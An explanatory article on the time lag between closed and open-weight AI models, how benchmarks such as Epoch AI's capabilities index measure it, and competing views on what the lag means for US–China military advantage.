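# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones, and what the lag says about lasting military advantage

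## What the lag measures, and why it is read as a gauge of military advantage

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the strongest AI models are closed. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access instead. Open-weight models of similar ability have followed some months later, and since early 2025 most of the leading ones have come from Chinese companies. Published estimates of this delay, called the lag, range from about two months to ten. People debating the rivalry between the United States and China often treat the lag as a measure of how long an American lead in AI, including a military one, can last.

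### Weights, access and tests

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs on data the developer has chosen. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the weights, so whoever has a copy of them has the model, though usually not the data or code used to make it.

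A downloaded model can still be hard to run. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has more than a trillion parameters and is a download of over 600 gigabytes, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, a guide from December 2025. One enthusiast ran a compressed version on a personal computer, where it produced half a token (roughly, a fragment of a word) per second. Practical use takes a cluster of specialised chips or a rented service, which rules out most hobbyists but not a government.

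Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host. The developer can turn a customer away, watch for misuse and withdraw the model, but it loses all these powers once it publishes the weights. Users of an open model can also remove its guardrails, the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. Researchers also benefit from having the weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, sorts researchers' uses of AI models into eight kinds and finds that five require the weights.

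Showing that one model has caught up with another requires testing both. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as science questions with known solutions or programming jobs that a computer can check. Single benchmarks are narrow, so several organisations combine many of them into one score per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Artificial Analysis, a testing company, publishes an Intelligence Index and, for comparisons over longer periods, a Progress Index. The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date.

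### One lag, worked through

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first "reasoning model", a type that works through a problem at length before it answers. It passed score levels on several benchmarks that no earlier model had reached. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, which passed several of the same levels. For a score *s*, the calculation is a subtraction:

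lag(*s*) = date the first open-weight model reached *s* − date the first closed model reached *s*

For the levels that o1-preview was the first closed model to reach and R1 the first open-weight model, that gives a lag of 130 days, or about 4.3 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also gets 130 days, by counting back from the day R1's weights became public to the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score on the Progress Index.

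The lag is a length of time, while the score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on one date. When R1 was released on 20 January 2025, the best closed model was the full o1, which had overtaken o1-preview when OpenAI released it in December. In the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, o1-preview has 136.0 points, R1 139.9 and o1 142.8. So at R1's release the lag behind o1-preview was over four months, and the score gap to o1 was about three points, which is well within Epoch AI's uncertainty for both scores.

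R1 scored nearly four points higher than o1-preview on the ECI. The closed model that had already reached R1's score was o1, which was then about five weeks old. The same release therefore gives a lag of 4.3 months at o1-preview's score and about five weeks at R1's. Both are correct, because a lag is measured at a particular score on a particular test, and a figure in months means little unless the reader knows both.

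The capability gap between open and closed models can widen even when the lag stays the same, because the gap also depends on how fast closed models improve. If closed models gain *r* points a month and open ones follow *L* months behind, the score gap is roughly *r* × *L*. With a four-month lag, the gap is four points if closed models gain one point a month and eight points if they gain two.

The size of a score gap also depends on the scale. In late 2026 the leading closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts them 18 points apart on the Intelligence Index, while Raschka puts them 31 points apart on the Progress Index. A lag given in months doesn't need to be converted between scales, which is probably one reason it is so common in policy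 debates.

### Looking backward and looking forward

The lag can be measured backward, as the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model equals, or forward, as the time until an open-weight model equals today's best closed one. The backward lag can be calculated as soon as someone has tested the models. In June 2026, for example, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. People could only guess when an open-weight model would match the best closed model of the time, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

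Nobody can know how long open-weight models will take to match a closed model until one does. Before that, the time since the closed model's release gives only a minimum. If no open-weight model has yet matched a closed model released 90 days ago, the lag for that level of capability will be more than 90 days.

If analysts average only the lags that have ended, and group them by the closed model's release date, recent leads look shorter than they are. A recent closed model that an open one matched in six weeks is already in the data, while an equally recent one that will stay unmatched for a year is missing. Grouping the lags by the open model's release date avoids this bias, but the resulting average describes leads that have just ended.

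The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 is both how long the lead of September 2024 would last, looking forward, and how far behind R1 was in January 2025, looking backward. Which date the figure describes matters a good deal when lags are changing. In the summer of 2024 the backward-looking lag was very small: Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, which was only a month older. A forecast that this parity would continue would have been wrong by September, when OpenAI released its reasoning models and opened a lead that lasted into the new year.

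Even the backward-looking figure depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the closed model it matched was 64 days old. By 3 December, with no better open model out, Raschka put the lag at 93 days, though neither model had changed. The lag grows by one day each day until the next strong open model appears, then drops. A lag "at release" will therefore always look better for open models than a lag "today" or an average over all days.

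### Open or closed, Chinese or American, released or held back

Much of the interest in how far open-weight models trail closed ones comes from a different comparison, between China and the United States, and writers conflate the two. Tom's Hardware, for instance, begins with an estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. A few paragraphs later, it presents the same three to six months as the gap between "Eastern and Western frontier intelligence".

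The United States and China each have both open-weight and closed models, as the table below shows, using lists from Epoch AI and Raschka. It is easy to mistake the lag between open and closed models for a lag between the two countries because the best open-weight model is currently Chinese and the best closed one is American.

| Developer's country | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-5.5 | Amazon Ergo, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 |
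| China | Qwen3-Max, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 |
| France | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Small |

Alibaba, for example, has published weights for Qwen models in a range of sizes but, as Understanding AI noted, kept the largest model of the Qwen3 generation closed. If Chinese companies did this more often, China would be closer to the American frontier than the open-weight lag suggests. The lag could also shrink without any Chinese laboratory improving, if an American company released a better open-weight model than Kimi K3.1 Pro, although China could download that model. On 3 December 2026 the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed Kimi by about three months on Raschka's measure.

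In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic separates its worry about how close the Chinese frontier can come to the American one from the question of whether weights are open, which it considers far less relevant to that worry. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in the policy that follows, but the distinction is sound.

Every lag discussed here runs from one public release to another, so it leaves out models that laboratories keep private. Epoch AI cautions that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, for example, as unreleased and without an ECI score. Raschka similarly cautions that laboratories may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models.

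The lag between releases can be shorter or longer than the time between the two developers' first having the capability, because each may have a working model before releasing it. If a closed laboratory has its model working *h* months before release, and the developer of the matching open-weight model has its own working *k* months before publishing the weights, the time between them is the lag plus *h* minus *k*. For example, if the lag is four months, *h* is three and *k* is one, that time is six months. Outsiders rarely know *h* or *k*. A government that works closely with a laboratory might, and it might also be able to use the model before release.

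### From a lag to a limit on advantage

A state wants to know how durable a military lead is, meaning how long it has a capability that its rival lacks. Nobody publishes this figure for AI, and the relevant capabilities are often secret. The lag is public, measured in months and updated with every major release, so it is a natural substitute.

One argument for reading the lag as a gauge of military advantage is that it seems to set an upper limit on how long a lead can last. Suppose an American company releases a closed model that is useful for some military purpose, and the American armed forces get access to it while China's do not. Some months later, another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Any state can then download it without an export licence or a contract. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* observes that any company with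 servers can use open-weight models, and the same is true of a defence ministry. China may have built or stolen an equivalent earlier, but on this argument America's exclusive access ends when the weights are published, at the latest.

Policy already relies on this kind of reasoning, though it is usually applied to the gap between the United States and China rather than to open weights. In a paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian quotes this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports asking people in Washington, "How far ahead is far ahead?" None of them had a clear answer. She concludes from the policies on offer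 that their implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better. She also doubts that the measurements drive the debate at all, because talk of China catching up has continued even as evaluations have repeatedly put Chinese models months behind.

The argument for an upper limit rests on several assumptions. One is that models with equal benchmark scores are equally useful for the military task in question, though the benchmark questions may not resemble that task. Another is that the leading state did not have the capability long before the public release, since the lag is counted from that release. A third is that a rival that downloads a model can put it to work about as fast as the leader did, although armed forces take time to bring any new tool into routine use. If any of these assumptions is false, a lead could last longer than the lag, perhaps much longer.

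## Three readings of the lag

Writers on military AI draw three conclusions from the lag. Some think a lead of a few months is too short to build a strategy on. Others, including Anthropic and much of the US government, think such a lead is valuable and that policy can lengthen it. A third group considers the lag a poor measure of military advantage, which they think comes from how widely and how well a state uses the technology. Many writers hold parts of two of these views.

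### A lead too short to keep

In earlier technology competitions, a rival needed years or decades to reproduce a discovery. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, argues that in AI the delay is now months or even weeks. It acknowledges that the United States has real strengths, such as far more private investment than any other country, but questions whether American breakthroughs bring "durable, exclusive military advantage". Its reason is that the main algorithmic advances cross borders through open publications, open model releases and the movement of researchers, which it calls "idea fluidity".

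Advocates of this view add that the United States has tried to hold its lead and failed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from earlier estimates of 12 to 14. An April 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, gives almost the same figures. Asia Society points out that the gap narrowed while Washington was steadily tightening its controls on chip exports. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the gap might have closed even faster without the controls. Asia Society also argues that even artificial general intelligence would be a fast-changing ecosystem that competitors could replicate, and cites America's nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years.

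Open weights make the problem worse for the leader, because a rival no longer has to reproduce anything. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* says Chinese companies are giving away the same capability on which American firms have built multi-trillion-dollar valuations. Rivals can also copy the abilities of closed models, according to Elbaum (2026) in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*. The Pentagon builds many of its systems on publicly released frontier models, so an adversary can obtain those models' abilities without breaking into a military network.

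A second article in The Cipher Brief, published after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, cites estimates that Chinese open models trail by three to six months, or closer to seven on Epoch AI's figures. It calls a lead of that size "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint" because armed forces work on a scale of years. James Marks, a retired US Army general, argues in Fortune (2026) that AI is changing too quickly for "static controls" to secure American leadership. He would rely instead on a broad base of innovation and have the Pentagon buy from several suppliers, including makers of open-weight models.

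This view assumes that good weights will stay free, and they may not. The Hindustan Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreigners' access to Chinese technology, possibly including downloads of open-weight models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, smaller states would lose a lot, though China would still have the models.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, and much of the press took it as proof that America had lost its lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* began by declaring that America's "commanding lead" was over. It said American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. As recently as April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, had put DeepSeek's newest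 model about eight months behind. K3 was now beating the best American models in one set of coding tests. Axios acknowledged that American laboratories might pull ahead again with models they were still building, but thought China had shown it could close such a gap quickly.

Other outlets drew lessons for policy. Liu (2026) wrote in CNN's *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* that the model renewed doubts about export controls and challenged the industry's belief that leading AI requires enormous spending on data centres. Analysts made a similar point about the limits of chip controls in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts*. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* compared K3 with Amodei's claim ten weeks earlier that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. That comparison is shaky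 because most of the tests on which K3 did well did not measure cyber capabilities.

Nobody outside Moonshot could download K3 when these articles appeared. The company had promised to release the weights on 27 July. The size of the jump also depended on which index was used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blog post published a day after the announcement, compared K3 with the American models closest to it in score. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Epoch AI had not yet calculated an ECI score for K3, so the blogger estimated it from early results. The shorter lag fits the headlines, while the longer one is close to the lag between o1-preview and R1 eighteen months earlier.

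US officials accused Moonshot of cheating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" and accused Chinese firms of stealing intellectual property through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Thorbecke's *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, agreed with him. Kratsios also claimed that Moonshot had broken export controls by developing K3 on Nvidia chips. The commentary notes that neither company had publicly addressed the chip allegation. Moonshot denied the distillation charge, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the US of "AI hegemonism", according to The Indian Express' *What Chinese AI model Kimi’s success says about the next phase*.

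Much of the American industry took the other side. Thorbecke describes a letter in which 179 startups and founders urged the administration not to ban foreign models. A second letter, signed by Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, among others, defended distillation as a widely used technique. Anthropic signed neither. The accusations offer a different explanation of K3. If Moonshot got close by copying American models and using restricted chips, its success shows how badly the United States enforced its controls, and is weaker evidence about whether controls can work.

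### A lead worth lengthening

Amodei had already made that argument about DeepSeek in early 2025, soon after R1 came close to the American frontier at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he denied that the model had weakened the case for restricting chips and said he thought it had made the restrictions "even more existentially important". That January, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, had urged the incoming administration to combine proactive development with strong export controls in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). His colleague Tarun Chhabra made a narrower version of the argument to the Senate in December 2025, testifying that chips and the tools to make them were the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

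Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case that a lead of months matters. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks without human help. With its help, Mozilla fixed more Firefox security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The paper argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. For some weeks or months, only the side with the model can find these vulnerabilities. The paper also predicts that the stakes will rise with each later model, and says a government that controls a new military capability can field it "in weeks, not years".

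The same paper argues that a lead in computing power reinforces itself. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models then help build their successors. According to the paper, Chinese laboratories have stayed close only because they exploit gaps in the export controls and distil American models on a large scale. Anthropic thinks that if the United States and its allies stopped both, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

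ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives this some independent support. It estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. The article calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. Distillation is one way to draft, but Chinese laboratories also copy efficiency gains that others have proven, buy the same specialised training data more cheaply, and pick up ideas from blog posts and parties. Measures against distillation would therefore restore only some of the difference, and export rules do not cover informal exchanges of ideas.

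Amodei (2026) gives his best-known statement of the view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He insists that the United States need not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Because the lead limits how far companies can slow down, he wants it to be "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian), to give democracies "breathing room". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei therefore asks Washington to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to block smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. He also wants Washington to prevent unauthorised distillation. Anthropic would gain commercially from most of these measures.

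US officials mostly share the aim of keeping the US lead, whatever they think of the slowdown. In a June 2026 clip played on the Brookings podcast, Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and that the United States wanted to keep its lead. A month later he threatened sanctions over K3. President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down but also stressed the importance of staying ahead, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless.

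The government's measures are much milder than those Amodei asks for. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that the administration still barred sales of the most advanced chips but was willing to sell China the somewhat weaker Nvidia H200. It had also held back from sanctioning Chinese companies over distillation. One reason is that China can restrict the rare earths that go into American missiles and drones. So even if lengthening the lag is sound policy in principle, it could fail because Washington judges the consequences too harmful.

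### Advantage through adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the contest to be first gets too much attention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he examines how past industrial revolutions changed the ranking of states. He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, can be used in many industries and take decades to have their full effect, and that the country that gains most is the one that spreads them through its whole economy. That depends heavily on how many ordinary engineers can work with the technology. The usual account instead holds that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States rose further by spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing across many trades. Ding counts AI as a general-purpose technology.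 If he is right, a few months' difference in release dates is small compared with the years that adoption takes.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that whether a state adopts a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far the organisation has to change. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier but used it largely to support its battleships, while the American and Japanese navies learned to build a fleet's striking power around it. If his theory holds for open-weight models, free weights reduce the money needed but not the organisational change. An army that can download a model may still be unable to reorganise its staff work around it.

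Several recent defence writers argue along these lines. In an assessment of the Pentagon's AI strategy, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2026) thinks the United States could overtake China by being faster to learn, to integrate and to replace whatever doesn't work. It also warns that the strategy's forced data sharing would give spies and attackers more targets. An opinion piece in Stars and Stripes (2026) identifies America's edge as "the speed with which we turn innovation into military power". NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes a race to deploy analytics in operations, citing the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, and sees no single way to win that race.

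The argument has Chinese advocates too. Huang Ping, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, suggests that in the rivalry with the United States "innovative resilience may matter more than the capacity for breakthrough innovations". Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* summarizes his thesis as going from 1 to 10 (developing existing inventions) rather than from 0 to 1 (making new ones).

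People who think China is winning on adoption often point to usage figures. The Hindustan Times reported that customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, used the top American and Chinese laboratories' systems about equally in May 2026. In June, use of the American systems rose by two-thirds, while use of the Chinese ones tripled. But OpenRouter's customers are not a sample of all businesses, and Anthropic maintains that large companies still adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed ones. Data on commercial adoption also provide little evidence about armies.

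Anthropic ranks the intelligence of models first among four fronts of competition, but concedes that China could "overcome an intelligence deficit" by integrating slightly weaker systems faster into its economy and security services. China could therefore have an advantage in using AI even if its models lag far behind.

### Ambitions taken for achievements

Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, thinks many claims about China's strengths outside the frontier are wrong. She examines six of them, three about inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data) and three about results (commercial success, use of open weights, and diffusion through the economy). She argues that in each area, people often treat a stated ambition, usually from a central policy document, as something China has already achieved. They also mistake raw resources for useful capability and a few striking examples for the general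 pattern.

Electricity is a resource that can be mistaken for a capability. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for missing chips. The famous researchers who returned from America to lead Chinese laboratories are exceptions. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. China's supposed wealth of data matters less than it once did, because the final stages of training, which need specialised data, use a growing share of computing power. By one estimate, these stages accounted for about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and are projected to reach 55 per cent by late 2026.

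She argues that beliefs like these increase the demand for an ever larger lead and turn "get ahead first" into a standing argument against regulating the pace of AI. Her case counts against inferring Chinese strength in adoption from Chinese plans for it. It does not refute Ding's and Horowitz's theories, since a state can be bad at adoption and lose as a result. Ding himself has argued that China is weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them.

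### Where the readings part

The disagreement is partly about the length of the lag and partly about its direction. Asia Society puts the lag at two to three months and CAISI at eight, a difference large enough to support different policies. Scaling01's trend lines project that Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never catch up on the ECI, so the answer to whether the lag is growing depends on which index one trusts.

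People also disagree about what determines the length of the lag. If ideas spread on their own and followers need little else, controls can at best delay their catching up. If followers depend on American chips and the outputs of American models, the lag is partly a result of policy, and stricter enforcement should lengthen it. Both sides cite the same Chinese releases, so settling the question requires evidence about how the models were trained and what their makers copied.

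Anthropic and The Cipher Brief contradict each other on how a lag between models carries over to armed forces. Anthropic expects a new capability to reach the field within weeks, while The Cipher Brief expects it to take years. Horowitz's theory allows for either, depending on how much an army must change to use the capability.

The last disagreement is over whether a few months can matter at all. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination, and complains that Amodei asserts the link more than he demonstrates it. Researchers at RAND describe one way an early lead could become a lasting advantage in the economy. A lead in artificial general intelligence lasts if capability, deployment and reinvestment reinforce one another and widen the gap; otherwise it is temporary. If such a loop exists, a four-month lead could matter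 a great deal even though no single model stays unmatched for long.

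## Estimates from public benchmarks

Most published estimates of the lag use public benchmark results. They draw on much the same models and release dates, yet range from about two months to nearly ten. Some of the spread comes from the choice of benchmarks, but a surprising amount comes from smaller decisions, such as what counts as catching up and whether to average over days or over scores.

### How Epoch AI turns many tests into one score

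A single benchmark is a poor measure of the gap between open and closed models. In an early comparison, Epoch AI tested OpenAI's o1 against Phi-4, then the best downloadable model on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. o1 led by 20 percentage points on that benchmark and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The scores alone don't show whether Phi-4 was weaker at mathematics than at science or the mathematics test simply spread the two models' scores further apart.

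The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this through item response theory, a method that school examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The formula linking them is an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent.

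Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1 (both numbers are invented). A model with a capability of 150 should score 73 per cent on it, and a model at 160 should score 88 per cent. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and the same steepness, the same two models should score 27 and 50 per cent. The same 10-point gap in capability therefore produces a gap of 15 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 23 on the harder one.

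Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores, using a computer to search for the values whose predicted scores come closest to the real ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if each shares some benchmarks with a third, so Epoch AI can add hard new benchmarks without dropping older models.

The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. Epoch AI set the scale by choosing 130 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Those models came out in June 2024 and August 2025, so the closed frontier gained roughly 1.5 points a month over that period.

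Summarizing each model with one number can be misleading, because it means assuming that models differ mainly in a single general ability. A model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at science gets a score in between, and its lag in either skill may be quite different from its lag on the index.

Epoch AI measures the lag on the index by taking the best open-weight model and finding the last day on which no closed model scored higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has 151.6 points in Epoch AI's May 2026 data. GPT-5 is below it at 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, is above it at 153.5. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release, Kimi K2.6 was 153 days, or five months, behind when it appeared and 191 days behind by 28 May.

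That calculation treats the scores as exact, but they are uncertain. Epoch AI measures the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample from all its benchmark results, allowing repeats, and refits the whole index each time. Kimi K2.6's score could plausibly lie between 148 and 159, and Gemini 3 Pro's between 151 and 161. Much of this uncertainty is probably shared, so the models may still be comparable despite the wide intervals. Most recent models' intervals extend about eight points above their scores and only three below, which suggests that refitting tends to move all the scores together. Epoch AI therefore compares the two models within each fit and counts how often the open one scores higher.

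### Three months, then four

In its first report on the subject, from late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and that the computing power used to train them lagged by a similar amount. Epoch relied on individual benchmarks because the ECI did not exist yet.

In October 2025, in its first estimate based on the index, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (rounded down to three in the headline). The 90 per cent confidence interval was 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, about the distance from o3 to GPT-5, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch AI also thought the gap at the end of the period looked larger than it was, because some new open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did not have enough benchmark results to get a score.

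In the next estimate, which covered 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average score gap of 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11.

The four-month average lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin, meaning that the open model comes out ahead in fewer than 5 per cent of the bootstrap fits. If it instead requires the open model to have the higher score, the lag rises to six months.

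The estimated lag depends on how small a difference in scores counts as a tie. In the October 2025 data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 128.1 points, just below the 128.4 of GPT-4o, which was 71 days old when Llama came out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading closed model, had 130.0. Epoch AI rated Llama on a par with Claude because it considered a two-point difference to be within the noise. It likewise counted DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, as having caught up with GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months.

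Under this rule, noisier scores make open models count as having caught up more often, which shortens the estimated lag. A model with few test results and a very uncertain score can count as matching the frontier because nobody has shown that it is worse.

Six months is probably the better estimate of the true delay on this index. The 8-point score gap supports this, since the closed frontier gains 1.5 points a month and would take more than five months to gain 8. Four months, the figure people nearly always give when they quote Epoch AI, is closer to how long closed models had been demonstrably ahead.

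The two estimates, of three months and four, aren't directly comparable, although Epoch AI describes the newer gap as slightly larger. The first covers nearly three years, and the second covers five months. They also average different things. The first averages how long open models took to reach each score level, while the second averages how far back the matching closed model lies on each day.

These two averages can differ even for the same history. If a better closed model comes out every two months and an open model matches each one exactly four months later, every score level has a lag of four months. But on the day an open model matches a closed one, the next closed model has already been out for two months. Epoch AI's daily figure therefore starts at two months, climbs to four, and drops back to two when the next open model arrives, for an average of three. The change of method should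 have lowered the 2026 figure, if anything, so it can't explain the rise. The rise could easily be due to uncertainty in the first estimate, which has a wide interval.

Epoch AI says even its newer estimate of the lag may be too short, both because closed laboratories hold back some models and because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Developers of open models may tune them harder to the public tests. The US government's CAISI, which uses some unpublished tests, estimated a lag of about eight months.

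### Why the Chinese lag comes out longer

Epoch AI has also used the index to compare countries. It found that every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The longest gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

The seven-month lag for Chinese models is twice the 3.5 months that Epoch AI found for open models over nearly the same period. One reason is that the best open model was often not Chinese. In the summer of 2024 it was Meta's Llama, which scored 128.1 in the October 2025 data, while Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released about six weeks earlier, scored 125.5. Llama therefore shortened the lag for open models without affecting the lag for Chinese models.

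The two studies also use different rules. In the comparison of countries, a Chinese model counts as matching an American one only if it scores within one point, a much narrower margin than the statistical test allows. That study also averages over days, so the long wait for a Chinese match to GPT-4 strongly affects the result. Its seven-month lag is therefore best compared with the stricter six-month figure for open models in 2026, when nearly all the leading open models were Chinese. These two lags are similar, and Epoch AI also notes the close resemblance.

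With a fixed one-point margin, a small revision of the scores can change the lag by months. On 1 December 2025, the day DeepSeek released V3.2, the best Chinese model in the scores Epoch AI used for its comparison was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had 146.8, more than a point higher, so the lag was seven and a half months. By May 2026 Epoch AI had refitted the index, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had risen from 144.6 to 146.5, while o3 had risen only to 147.3. V3.2 is now within a point of o3, so the same rule counts them as equal. The first American model more than a point ahead is now GPT-5, released in August, which reduces the lag on 1 December to less than four months.

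Averaging over three years smooths out some of these jumps, but a lag quoted for a single day will probably change when new test results come in.

### Mozilla's estimate from time horizons

Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, in a report it updated in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used a different kind of measurement, the time horizon, which comes from the research nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted one trend to the closed models and another to the open ones, then measured the gap between them.

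By Mozilla's fit, the best closed models could handle tasks that take an expert 8 to 12 hours, and that length was doubling every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.7, so the best open models on the same date could handle tasks of roughly five to seven hours.

In Mozilla's calculation, open models' horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the lag would shrink by 1.6 months with each doubling and reach zero in about 11 months, and open models would overtake closed ones in the summer of 2027. That date depends heavily on the two fitted rates. If open horizons were in fact doubling every 4.7 months, open models would take more than two years to catch up. The 4.4-month lag estimate is more reliable than the rates because it depends mostly on where the models stood in 2026.

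Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told TIME that its report was partly advocacy. Still, its estimate of 4.4 months is not conspicuously low, and Tom's Hardware notes that it agrees with Epoch AI's four. That agreement makes Mozilla's estimate look a little better supported than it is, because Epoch AI's four months depends on the generous rule.

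Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months applies to models running on a hosting company's machines, and its other results are less favourable to open models. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla lists at least 64 AI chips in its configuration for Kimi K3 and reports that most of those who hold this open model cannot run it. A small armed force running a model on its own hardware in the field would be further behind than any of the headline lags suggest.

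### Trackers built on Artificial Analysis scores

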